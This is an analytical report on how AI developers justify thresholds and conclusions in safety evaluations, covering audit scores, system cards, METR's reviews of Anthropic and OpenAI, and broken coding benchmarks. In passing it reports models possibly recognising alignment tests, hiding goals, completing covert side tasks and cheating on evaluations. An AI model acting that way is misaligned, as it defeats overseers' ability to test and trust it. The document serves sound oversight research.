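| Thresholds | Justify | – | – | – |
| Conclusion that the risk is acceptable | Justify | – | – | Justify the assumptions |
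| Outside evaluators | Justify having none; explain the choice of one | – | Describe any conflict of interest | – |

As the table's columns show, the Code and the Network's guidance almost complement each other. A developer that followed both would have to justify its tests, thresholds and conclusion. But developers have agreed only to the Code, which doesn't require them to justify their tests.

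Developers can base their policies on templates. METR (2025) released a safety framework template into the public domain, with sections on risk tiers, deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and selecting or building suitable evaluations. NIST is also working on templates for public documents about datasets and models, which should help organisations with few resources, according to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*. A template can stop a small team from forgetting something important, but it can also supply wording that sounds like a reason without giving one. As a quick test, a reviewer could check whether any developer could have pasted in the same sentence. If so, the sentence can't explain why a particular developer set its threshold at 45%.

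### Reasons that developers can't publish

Some details of safety tests are dangerous to publish. For example, a good test of whether a model helps to make a biological weapon may contain correct instructions for making one. ISED therefore suggests different levels of disclosure for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the model's developer. An evaluator who can't publish a dataset should explain how they built and validated it, and perhaps provide harmless synthetic examples. ISED would also keep a large share of ordinary test questions private, because developers might otherwise train models on them and make the test useless.

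Under the Code, the AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Developers must also record what access outside evaluators had to the model, and can arrange for the evaluators to send that information directly to the AI Office. The public gets only a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Developers may remove sensitive commercial information from it, along with anything that would weaken their safeguards. If the summary gives no reason for a threshold, readers can't tell whether the developer removed the reason on one of these grounds or never gave one. California's rule on redactions is better in this respect, because developers must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years.

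McCaslin and colleagues rely on third-party attestation, in which an independent body vouches for what the developer withholds. This works well for descriptions. For example, a government institute can look at a secret test and confirm that it has 300 questions written by virologists.

Attesting to a justification is harder. An institute might say that it has seen the developer's reasons for a 60% threshold, or that it has examined those reasons and agrees with them. The second statement is worth much more, but a hurried reader could easily mistake the first for it. For its attestation to be useful, the institute would have to state what it saw, what it checked and whether it had any objections.

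Developers can often publish a reason even when they have to hide the material it concerns. For example, "We removed twelve questions because our three virologists disagreed about the answers" reveals nothing about viruses. The long entry about the network task in the infrastructure example also contains nothing that would help an attacker. But a developer might call it commercially sensitive because it would embarrass them by showing that the release date left no time for the repair.

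## What reasons do published AI safety reports give?

Most published reports on AI safety evaluations give some reasons, but these usually concern the evaluation as a whole. Evaluators seldom explain particular choices, and developers often don't explain how the test scores support the conclusion that a model is safe enough to release.

### Twenty reports and their scores

Staufer and colleagues tested their audit card on 20 reports that developers and outside evaluators published between 2023 and 2025. For each item on the card, a report got 2 points if it covered the item comprehensively, 1 if minimally and 0 if not at all.

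| Item | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Justifications | 1.10 |
| Review and feedback | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity (selection and payment of evaluators) | 0.15 |

Eighteen of the 20 reports gave some justification, but usually in general terms that weren't tied to specific choices of method. Only four got full marks for justification. A report could presumably earn a single point by explaining why cyberattacks are dangerous, without explaining why the evaluators chose their particular tasks.

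Three of the four came from outside evaluators, one from Apollo Research and two from government AI safety institutes. The seven outside reports in the sample average 1.4 points for justification, and the thirteen developers' reports average 0.9. But the sample is small, and an outside evaluator's report contains little besides the evaluation, while a developer also has to describe the model and its uses.

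The reports scored lowest on the facts a reader needs to judge a reason. For example, an evaluator might write that it used a simple harness to keep the results comparable with last year's. That reason is sound if the evaluator had two months and could have built something better, but it may be an excuse if the evaluator had only three days. Only 7 of the 20 reports stated what resources the evaluators had, such as time, computing power and access to the model. Only 3 gave any details of how the evaluators were selected or on what terms they worked, and those details mostly concerned the people who took the tests as human baselines.

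None of the reports stated what would make its findings obsolete, such as further training or a new use for the model. A team that kept decision records would already have some of this information, because each record includes what would reverse the choice.

Staufer and colleagues also interviewed ten experts. One, who builds evaluations and writes reports on them, said that reports often lack details about the evaluators because the writers are short of time or believe the technical details are enough to show that the evaluation is good. Reporting also varies within companies. The average scores of Google DeepMind's four documents across the nine items ranged from 0.56 to 1.44.

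Staufer and colleagues scored only the reporting, not how well the tests were carried out. A study of this kind can show whether reports give reasons and how specific those reasons are, but not whether writing them changed the evaluation. To test that, someone would have to compare similar teams with and without the requirement, or at least compare one team's work before and after it. All 20 reports came out before the European duties took effect in August 2025, so at best they are the "before" half of such a comparison.

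### Why the scores were supposed to mean safety

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, looked more closely at three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They checked each report's chemical and biological benchmarks against STREAM, a reporting standard that all three researchers had helped to write. Because they found that applying even a detailed rubric took subjective judgment, two of the researchers scored every criterion separately for most benchmarks and wrote down a rationale. All three then met to settle disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote, and asked the companies' safety teams for objections before finishing.

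Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, at least one report fully met eight, and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the other seven, even partly. Individual benchmarks met fewer criteria, because each developer tended to include details that the others left out. OpenAI fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best benchmark met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

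These were probably among the better reports in the industry. Reed and colleagues chose them for their detail, and some other companies had published no report on their leading models.

No developer stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for many individual benchmarks, which is more than most developers did, but it didn't explain how they combine, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic would call a model dangerous if it crossed three of six. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance but doesn't publish them. Reed and colleagues accept that a developer may have good reason to weigh all the evidence together, and that this is hard to reduce to a rule beforehand. They still want developers to publish an example of evidence that would have pointed to a higher risk, even if it isn't binding. For instance, a developer could write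 that it would have reached the opposite conclusion if the model had beaten virologists on both troubleshooting tests and had also helped novices do better in a laboratory.

The report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gives a reason that explains little. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) quotes Google DeepMind's reason for thinking that the model lacked dangerous capabilities: it "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". A model might count as inconsistent whether it succeeds 60% or 95% of the time. DeepMind mentioned open-ended attempts to draw out dangerous help, but the only results it published were scores on six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison.

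Reed and colleagues added the human scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. On one of these, the experts had taken a harder version, so the comparison favors the model. These results don't prove that the model was dangerous, because multiple-choice questions leave out most of what makes building a weapon difficult. DeepMind may have had an excellent reason for discounting them, but its report doesn't state it.

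A developer can also describe a choice accurately and still leave readers with the wrong impression. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, and stated that it had used a version with one correct answer per question. After that report came out, the test's makers recommended a harder version in which the model must find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had probably stopped distinguishing better models from weaker ones. OpenAI could not have followed the later recommendation, but it could have warned that the format might hide progress. It did explain the effects of its changes to another test, on laboratory protocols, so it did not leave out such explanations as a general policy.

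### The forum critique

Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks what AI companies do about safety. He wrote about the same three developers a few months before Reed and colleagues did, and he was more critical. He concluded that the companies usually don't explain why their results indicate safety, even when the results look alarming.

His first example is the biology section of the o3 report. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices meaningfully in creating known biological threats. It supported this with four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI considered the first test nearly saturated because o3 scored close to the maximum. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat the human experts. These results could easily support the conclusion that o3 could already give novices meaningful help. OpenAI didn't explain why it concluded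 otherwise or what score would have changed its mind.

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities but that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not. It repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable, but Sonnet 4 could be less capable than Opus 4 and still have dangerous biological capabilities.

One commenter on the post defended Anthropic's thresholds, which Stein-Perlman considers absurdly high in at least two cases. The commenter argued that current tests don't require a long memory or learning on the job, so a high score is weak evidence of what a model can do in practice. If so, a high threshold is reasonable. This is a justification that readers can dispute, for instance by pointing out that some attacks don't require a long memory. Anthropic should have provided it itself.

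Another commenter asked "So what?" Stein-Perlman replied that he didn't know and didn't expect evaluation results to affect companies' decisions much. If he is right, better explanations would inform outsiders but have little effect on which models companies release.

His examples are stronger evidence about these three reports than about the companies' evaluations in general, because he read the reports as a critic and calls his examples of poor elicitation cherry-picked. But Reed and colleagues, who used a scoring procedure and gave the companies a chance to object, found the same main gap.

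### Reasons that readers can hold against later choices

Once a reason is on record, outsiders can compare it with what the developer does next. Stein-Perlman found two such cases at Anthropic.

The first concerns how many attempts a model gets at each AI research task. Anthropic had planned to allow ten and count the task as passed if one succeeded, because if a model passes a task 10% of the time, someone can probably improve it to pass much more often. Later it gave models one attempt. If attempts are independent, a model with a 10% success rate would pass about 65% of the time under the old rule and 10% of the time under the new one. Allowing one attempt costs less and makes models easier to compare, but readers can tell from Anthropic's original reason that the new rule will usually miss a model that could probably be improved to pass much more often. Google DeepMind moved toward allowing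 more attempts. It had reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

The second case concerns LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that it considered the tests saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. In its report on Claude 4, it stated that the models were below the threshold on these tests and did not mention the earlier judgment. Something may have changed between the two reports, and a decision record would have required the team to write down what it was.

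Neither case shows that having to write reasons made Anthropic choose better. But if it had written less, nobody outside the company could have noticed the inconsistency. A developer worried about this kind of criticism has an incentive to give vaguer reasons or none.

When a report doesn't give reasons, it is also hard to tell whether a low score reflects weak elicitation or a weak model. On part of a test of AI research skills, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 when Anthropic ran it, and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's but did not explain the difference. Stein-Perlman suspects that Anthropic's elicitation was poorer, though he allows that there may be a good reason. The difference between the two evaluators' scores for Sonnet 3.6 is ten times the difference between Anthropic's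 scores for the two models, so readers need that explanation to judge how fast the models are improving.

### Thresholds with nothing behind them

Developers set many of their thresholds in general safety policies rather than in reports on single models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve developers on 65 criteria, each from 0% to 100%. One group of criteria covers how developers analyse risk, including how they set and justify thresholds. The median score for this group was 17%, and the highest was OpenAI's 28%. A policy that combined the best provisions of all twelve would also have scored only 28%. On governance, which covers matters such as who makes decisions and who checks them, a policy combined in the same way would have scored 75%. Developers could therefore greatly improve their governance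 by copying each other, but could improve their thresholds only a little.

Before a developer can justify a threshold, it needs a risk tolerance, the greatest risk of harm it is willing to accept. All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and they often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. To justify a threshold of 45% on some test, a developer must argue that a model scoring just below 45% adds no more risk than the tolerance allows. If the developer has never stated a tolerance, it could defend 35% or 55% equally well.

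Developers also choose which risks get a threshold. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% on explaining why they left some risks out. (SaferAI, the organisation behind the assessment, had helped G42 write its policy.) Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored no more than 10% even though it gave an explicit reason for excluding risks from AI systems that act autonomously or copy themselves. It wrote that studies of how likely these risks are use immature methods and often lack a clear account of how the harm would happen. This explains why the risks are hard to measure, but it doesn't show that they are small.

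xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft of its policy and took them out of the final version in August 2025. Its model Grok 4 exceeded the draft thresholds on cyber tests. There are respectable reasons to drop a threshold, such as learning that the test behind it is bad. But as Stelling and colleagues point out, outsiders can't easily tell a legitimate revision from a weakened commitment unless the developer publishes a log of its changes with reasons.

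The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their methods. The researchers call the benchmark aspirational. They also scored what developers had promised in these policies, not what developers did. A developer could therefore score well with clearly defined thresholds that were far too high to catch a dangerous model, or score badly despite having excellent reasons in its internal files. Some policies have changed since, including Anthropic's, which got a new version in February 2026.

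### One judgment in four system cards

In 2026 Anthropic repeatedly had to judge whether AI had dramatically accelerated the company's research. The concern is that such acceleration could produce more dangerous models faster than anyone can make them safe. Anthropic's system cards show how the reasons for this judgment developed from model to model.

The first is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April. The model had improved on its predecessors by more than expected from the earlier trend. Anthropic attributed the extra improvement to factors other than AI-accelerated research. It placed the model below the threshold mainly because its staff had used the model extensively in their daily work, and it did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. Early claims that the model had produced large gains had not held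 up.

These reasons are directly relevant, because staff who use a model every day can notice failures that no benchmark covers, and following up the early claims was a real check. But outsiders can't repeat either. Anthropic also measured overall capability with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public score that combines many benchmarks. The company corrected the card the next day to make clear that its version was different from the public one.

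For later models, Anthropic relied heavily on comparison with other models. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded overall that the model's capabilities did not exceed those of Mythos Preview. In July, Anthropic described the research abilities of Claude Opus 5 as comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5. In September, it placed Claude Opus 5.5 "at or slightly above" Claude Mythos 5.1.

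If one model is below a threshold, another that is no better should be below it too. This is a good reason if the first judgment was sound and the comparison covers everything that matters. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepted the comparison for that model provided its lower price and higher speed didn't change the answer. Opus 5 cost half as much as Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable model on general release, so a research team could run about twice as many attempts for the same money. Differences described as "slightly above" also add up. Five successive improvements of 5% make a model 28% better than the original, although no single step looks important.

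Anthropic had fewer and fewer useful tests to rely on. According to thezvi, its autonomy tests were fully saturated by the time of Opus 5, so the company was judging "on vibes". That phrase is harsh, since the experience of hundreds of researchers is evidence, but readers can't check that evidence or see how much the researchers disagreed. Outside evaluators can end up in a similar position, as METR did when cheating made its time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable.

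Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. In the executive summary, Anthropic gives three reasons besides the comparison: the model remains far from substituting for its researchers, its own measurements show no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in how fast it develops models, and external testing produced consistent findings.

The second reason covers a case that the first misses, because AI could double the speed of research long before it replaces any researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had raised a similar objection to Anthropic's February risk report. The September wording is also more specific than that of the July summary, where Anthropic referred to a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. The two phrases may well describe the same threshold, but Anthropic doesn't connect them in the September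 summary, so a reader of only the two summaries can't tell whether the criterion changed.

A figure of 2× makes it clearer what would have reversed the finding, but "sustained" and "AI-attributable" are still very open to interpretation. In an invented example, a capability index that used to rise by 15 points a year now rises by 30, so the pace has doubled. If Anthropic attributes half of the additional 15 points to more computing power, AI accounts for an increase from 15 to 22.5, which is a 1.5× acceleration and below the threshold. If it attributes all 15 to AI, the model is at the threshold, even though the index is the same. Anthropic faced this kind of choice in April, when the gains were above the trend and it had to decide what had caused them. And if the pace had doubled for only two months, a developer could still say that the acceleration wasn't sustained. To make the finding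 easy to test, Anthropic would have to fix the period and the attribution method before it looked at the next measurements.

The external testing supports the finding less directly than the summary suggests. METR (2026) calls its contribution a preliminary evaluation. It had access to the model for 10 business days and used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model on a limited budget. METR says it did not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. It worked without payment and drafted its own summary, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

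METR also separated the question of whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research during the development of Opus 5.5 from the question of whether using Opus 5.5 would do so from now on. Internal measures of the pace of development are mainly evidence about the first question. The second matters more for a new model, and to answer it Anthropic needs capability tests or a forecast based on how its staff work with the model.

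Anthropic's reasons on biology are more specific. It concluded that Opus 5.5 could not do enough to help create novel biological or chemical weapons, because the model shared several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. A reader can infer that a model without those weaknesses would change the conclusion. For Opus 5, according to thezvi, the weaknesses included checking its own work unproductively and making tasks needlessly elaborate. Later models could well overcome both problems, so the reader also gets some idea of how long the conclusion will last.

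Anthropic did change one of its judgments. In July it rated the overall risk from misalignment, meaning from a model that acts against its developer's intentions, as very low. In September it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The likely reason is that incidents involving models' behaviour in cyber evaluations had made Anthropic less certain, as it says in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Nobody had listed such incidents beforehand as something that would change the rating.

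## What happens when the reasons are checked?

Outside reviewers have found and corrected errors by checking the reasons developers give for their safety conclusions. But none of the published corrections overturned a conclusion, and reviewers usually needed material that the developer hadn't published. Most of the evidence comes from METR, which has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments and one set of OpenAI's tests.

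### A survey of 16 employees

In early 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. Most of its autonomy tests were saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model, with better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it could.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) objected that this overstated the result. According to Anthropic's system card, three employees had first answered that it was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers to negative ones only after Anthropic followed up, which METR thought might have pressured them. Anyone who compared the risk report with the system card could have found this.

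METR found more when Anthropic gave it more information. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concerns another Anthropic document that relied on the same survey. This time Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. It also told METR that one of the five people, whom Anthropic had counted as a no, had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up.

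The survey's design was a bigger problem. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so Anthropic would have got the same result whether all 16 thought the chance was 40% or 1%. Yet Anthropic used the result to argue that the risk was very low. One heading also referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which METR thought might lead employees to understate what the model could do.

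METR expected Anthropic to correct the missing answer and to add that the survey had asked only about "modest" improvements to the harness. METR dropped those two objections from an updated version of its review. The objections to the survey's design remained, because rewording the report couldn't change what Anthropic had asked its staff.

In its original review, which it summarised in May (METR, 2026), METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. So the conclusion was probably right, but Anthropic's stated reasons didn't establish it. This matters because a developer that repeats the survey with a more capable model may not have other reassuring evidence.

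### What Anthropic changed

METR's review of the sabotage report covers the risk that Opus 4.6 would act on its own in ways that help cause a catastrophe. METR sent Anthropic a draft of the review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR then removed two significant objections and six minor ones.

One of the significant objections was to Anthropic's argument that its training was unlikely to give the model dangerous goals. Anthropic had mainly considered reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model is rewarded for success, and METR pointed out that such goals could also come from other stages. After the revision, METR rated the reasoning for this claim as sufficient and moved from "mostly agree" to "agree". All eight objections that METR removed were about how Anthropic had argued or explained its case, not how it had run a test.

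The remaining objections were harder to fix by rewriting. METR still thought the model might recognise Anthropic's alignment tests as tests, which would make good behaviour in them less informative. It also still considered the employee survey too weak to show what the model couldn't do. METR remained uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

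Anthropic also admitted privately that one of its experiments had methodological problems. The experiment tested whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, and the model had probably done worse than Anthropic reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability but slightly more worried that other experiments had faults nobody had caught. When METR (2026) published both versions of its review on 12 March, it still expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revised draft.

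An earlier review produced a clearer correction of fact. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models that Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions and asked it to confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. Several concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If a developer penalises a model for writing about bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing about them without giving them up.

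Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Before the revisions, METR had 17 minor and 6 significant objections. Its final review contained 9 minor and 3 significant objections, some of them new.

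The written answer gave METR a definite claim to ask about, though the claim could still be wrong. METR wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. By the time it published, it had done only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into the newer models.

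### A test repaired before release

OpenAI corrected one of its tests while preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify. It first trained the model for harmful uses itself, to see whether an attacker could bring it to the level of danger OpenAI calls "High". METR (2025) reviewed the method using a draft paper, details of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on another model, and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI would consider only changes it could make within 14 business days.

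METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three of four biology tests, so a new model's score on ProtocolQA could decide whether OpenAI classified that model as High. METR recommended extra checks on the test's robustness. It reports that an earlier version had overestimated performance, and that OpenAI then fixed the problems and reran all the models.

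This is the clearest case in METR's reviews where the evaluation itself improved. The repair made models look less capable, so checking doesn't always count against the developer. OpenAI also followed METR's advice to train the model on material more like ProtocolQA, which could have raised the model's score. OpenAI reported adopting 9 of the 17 recommendations. METR counted 8 as implemented and one as partly addressed.

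The one METR request that OpenAI only partly addressed was for clear criteria for the High classification and a justification of them. OpenAI replied that it made a holistic judgment. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI stated that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it registered them. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether the thresholds were sensible or whether OpenAI had kept to them. METR suggested that developers could show concrete thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before each evaluation that uses them.

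### The replacement benchmark

OpenAI's change of mind about SWE-bench shows that a stated reason can hold up when checked even if the choice it supports does not. SWE-bench gives a model a problem from a real software project and runs hidden tests on the model's code. In 2024 OpenAI had experts select 500 of these problems for a better version, SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark measures coding rather than safety, but OpenAI uses coding results when it makes decisions about deployment and safety.

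OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gave two reasons for dropping the benchmark. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that o3 often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, such as hidden tests that rejected correct solutions. Models had also seen some of the problems and answers in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead because it seemed less affected by this exposure. OpenAI's search for leaked answers had found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, and no model could recite a complete solution.

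Others could partly check OpenAI's reasons for recommending Pro, since they could also search for leaked answers, although OpenAI didn't publish its counts. But those reasons addressed only one of the two objections to Verified. OpenAI gave no evidence that Pro's hidden tests were fairer, and a careful reader could have noticed this in February.

On 8 July, OpenAI published an audit of Pro. According to *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgment. This process found 200 tasks (27.4%) broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinions before they saw the automated analysis, and their review found 249 tasks (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

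Pro may therefore have had worse tests than Verified, the benchmark it replaced. OpenAI audited 138 of Verified's 500 problems and found 59.4% of them flawed, which is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362.

The faults also make high scores hard to interpret. The best models had reached 80.3% on Pro, which is about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, 531 are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 105. Some broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete solution could pass, and others had tests that rejected good solutions.

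OpenAI audited a benchmark it had recommended, but it also had an interest in the result, because overly strict tests make its models look worse. In February it had audited only problems its own model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict but miss ones that were too lax. The July filter covered the whole public set and found both kinds.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. This comes closer to contradicting OpenAI's original reason, because a model that can look up an answer doesn't need to have memorised it. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its audit as it released GPT-5.6 Sol. By then, its recommendation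 had been in place for more than four months.

### What reviewers need, and what developers have promised

An effective check requires access to raw material, enough time, freedom to publish, and some consequence if the justification fails. In 2026 developers promised much more access than before, but they have promised little about consequences.

METR needed access to discover the missing survey answer. Access to transcripts can matter even more, since human review of them halved METR's time horizon for GPT-5.4. OpenAI has let METR and Apollo see its models' reasoning traces since GPT-5. In early 2026, METR assessed risks across Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

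In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with ongoing access much like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive this access. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, the team has six members, and Anthropic's staff may share almost anything with them except user data, legal data and details of model architecture.

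OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access Altman promised.

Access also depends on employees feeling free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

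Reviewers also need time before a model is released, when the developer can still repair a test or delay the release. METR's three reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments all concerned models already in public use. The review that uncovered the missing survey answer took more than seven weeks, much longer than the 10 business days that METR later had to test Opus 5.5. Embedded evaluators could work faster because they would already know the company's systems, and they could start before it set a release date. But the company might still release the model before they finished.

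The terms of publication have improved. In the two 2026 reviews, Anthropic could veto publication, although METR could disclose that a review was under way. Anthropic didn't use the veto, but METR rephrased one objection to reveal less about how the models had changed. OpenAI asked for a more awkward edit in the gpt-oss review. When discussing OpenAI's response on the criteria for High, METR had compared the published paper with an earlier draft, and OpenAI had it remove the comparison because drafts were confidential. Under the October arrangement, Anthropic can't prevent METR from publishing and can request redactions only in categories defined beforehand.

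Reviewers can still depend on a developer in other ways. METR takes no payment for this work, but companies give it access and free use of their models. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic chose as another embedded evaluator, has a more obvious conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

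The weakest part of checking justifications is the response when one fails. METR found Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, so the finding gave Anthropic little reason to restrict the model. METR can rate a problem "critical" if it makes METR significantly disagree with a conclusion, but it hasn't done so in any of these reviews, so it is unclear what a developer would do if a reviewer rejected its case for safety just before a release.

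Requesting an outside review can be optional. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested one of the August 2026 risk report, but had not done so when Mowshowitz (2026) commented on the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Whether the reasons helped

The cases are too few to show how often checking works, and they aren't a fair sample because they come from developers that agreed to be reviewed. Where a developer had a veto, the public sees only the reviews it allowed. METR's falling counts of objections can also mislead, because a developer can remove an objection by weakening a claim or explaining it better, without changing the evaluation.

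Access to tasks, methods and results probably helped the checkers more than the written reasons did. OpenAI's auditors found the faults in SWE-bench Pro by examining its tasks, and they would have found the same faults even if OpenAI had never explained its recommendation. METR's work on ProtocolQA also depended on seeing OpenAI's methods and knowing how o3 had scored.

Reasons can still help a reviewer decide where to look. Anthropic wrote that its judgment of Opus 4.6 rested primarily on the employee survey, so METR knew that a fault in the survey would matter more than one in a minor test. In the 2025 pilot report, Anthropic gave several kinds of evidence without making clear how much each one mattered. METR asked Anthropic to identify the evidence that would change the conclusion if it were wrong.

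## How can a better evaluation be told apart from better paperwork?

When Anthropic revised its sabotage report, METR withdrew eight objections, all about how Anthropic had argued its case rather than how it had run a test. The drop in objections therefore doesn't show that the evaluation itself improved. To find out whether written reasons make evaluations better, researchers need measures that better writing alone can't improve.

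Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, separates an intervention's outputs (what it produces) from its outcomes (what changes as a result). A decision record is an output. An outcome would be the team noticing, while writing the record, that the crashing network made the model look safe, and repairing the network. Several methods can measure such outcomes, but each can give misleading results.

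### Planting faults

A seeded fault is an error that a researcher plants in an evaluation to see whether anyone finds it. For example, the researcher might change a scorer to count network crashes as failures by the model. The researcher then measures the detection rate, which doesn't depend on how well anyone writes.

The rate at which evaluators find planted faults also gives a rough estimate of how many real faults they missed. Suppose they find 12 of 20 planted faults (60%) and 9 real ones. If they find real faults at the same rate, there were 15 and they missed 6. If they find real faults at half that rate, there were 30 and they missed 21.

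Planted faults may well be easier to find than real ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), the first 100 planted errors were so basic that AI models soon found nearly all of them. Making good ones required deleting information from the papers as well as inserting mistakes. Planting faults in safety evaluations probably requires both too, because a serious fault can be an omission, such as the lack of a test of movement between machines.

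An evaluator who objects to everything will find every planted error, so researchers also need clean material to measure false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses one clean copy of each paper and three copies with errors ranging from subtle to blatant. Spreading the errors over three copies keeps the number of errors in each copy closer to what a real paper would have.

Sometimes nobody could have detected a planted fault. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) planted faults in a simulated system with 24 components at three levels of demand (72 combinations). In 18 combinations, the system used the component too little for a fair comparison. In the other 54, they detected none of the faults that affected 15% of the component's normal activity and all of those that affected 95%. A researcher who plants a fault in a scorer should therefore check that at least some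 of the model's answers trigger the faulty rule. Otherwise, the researcher will blame evaluators for missing a fault that changed nothing.

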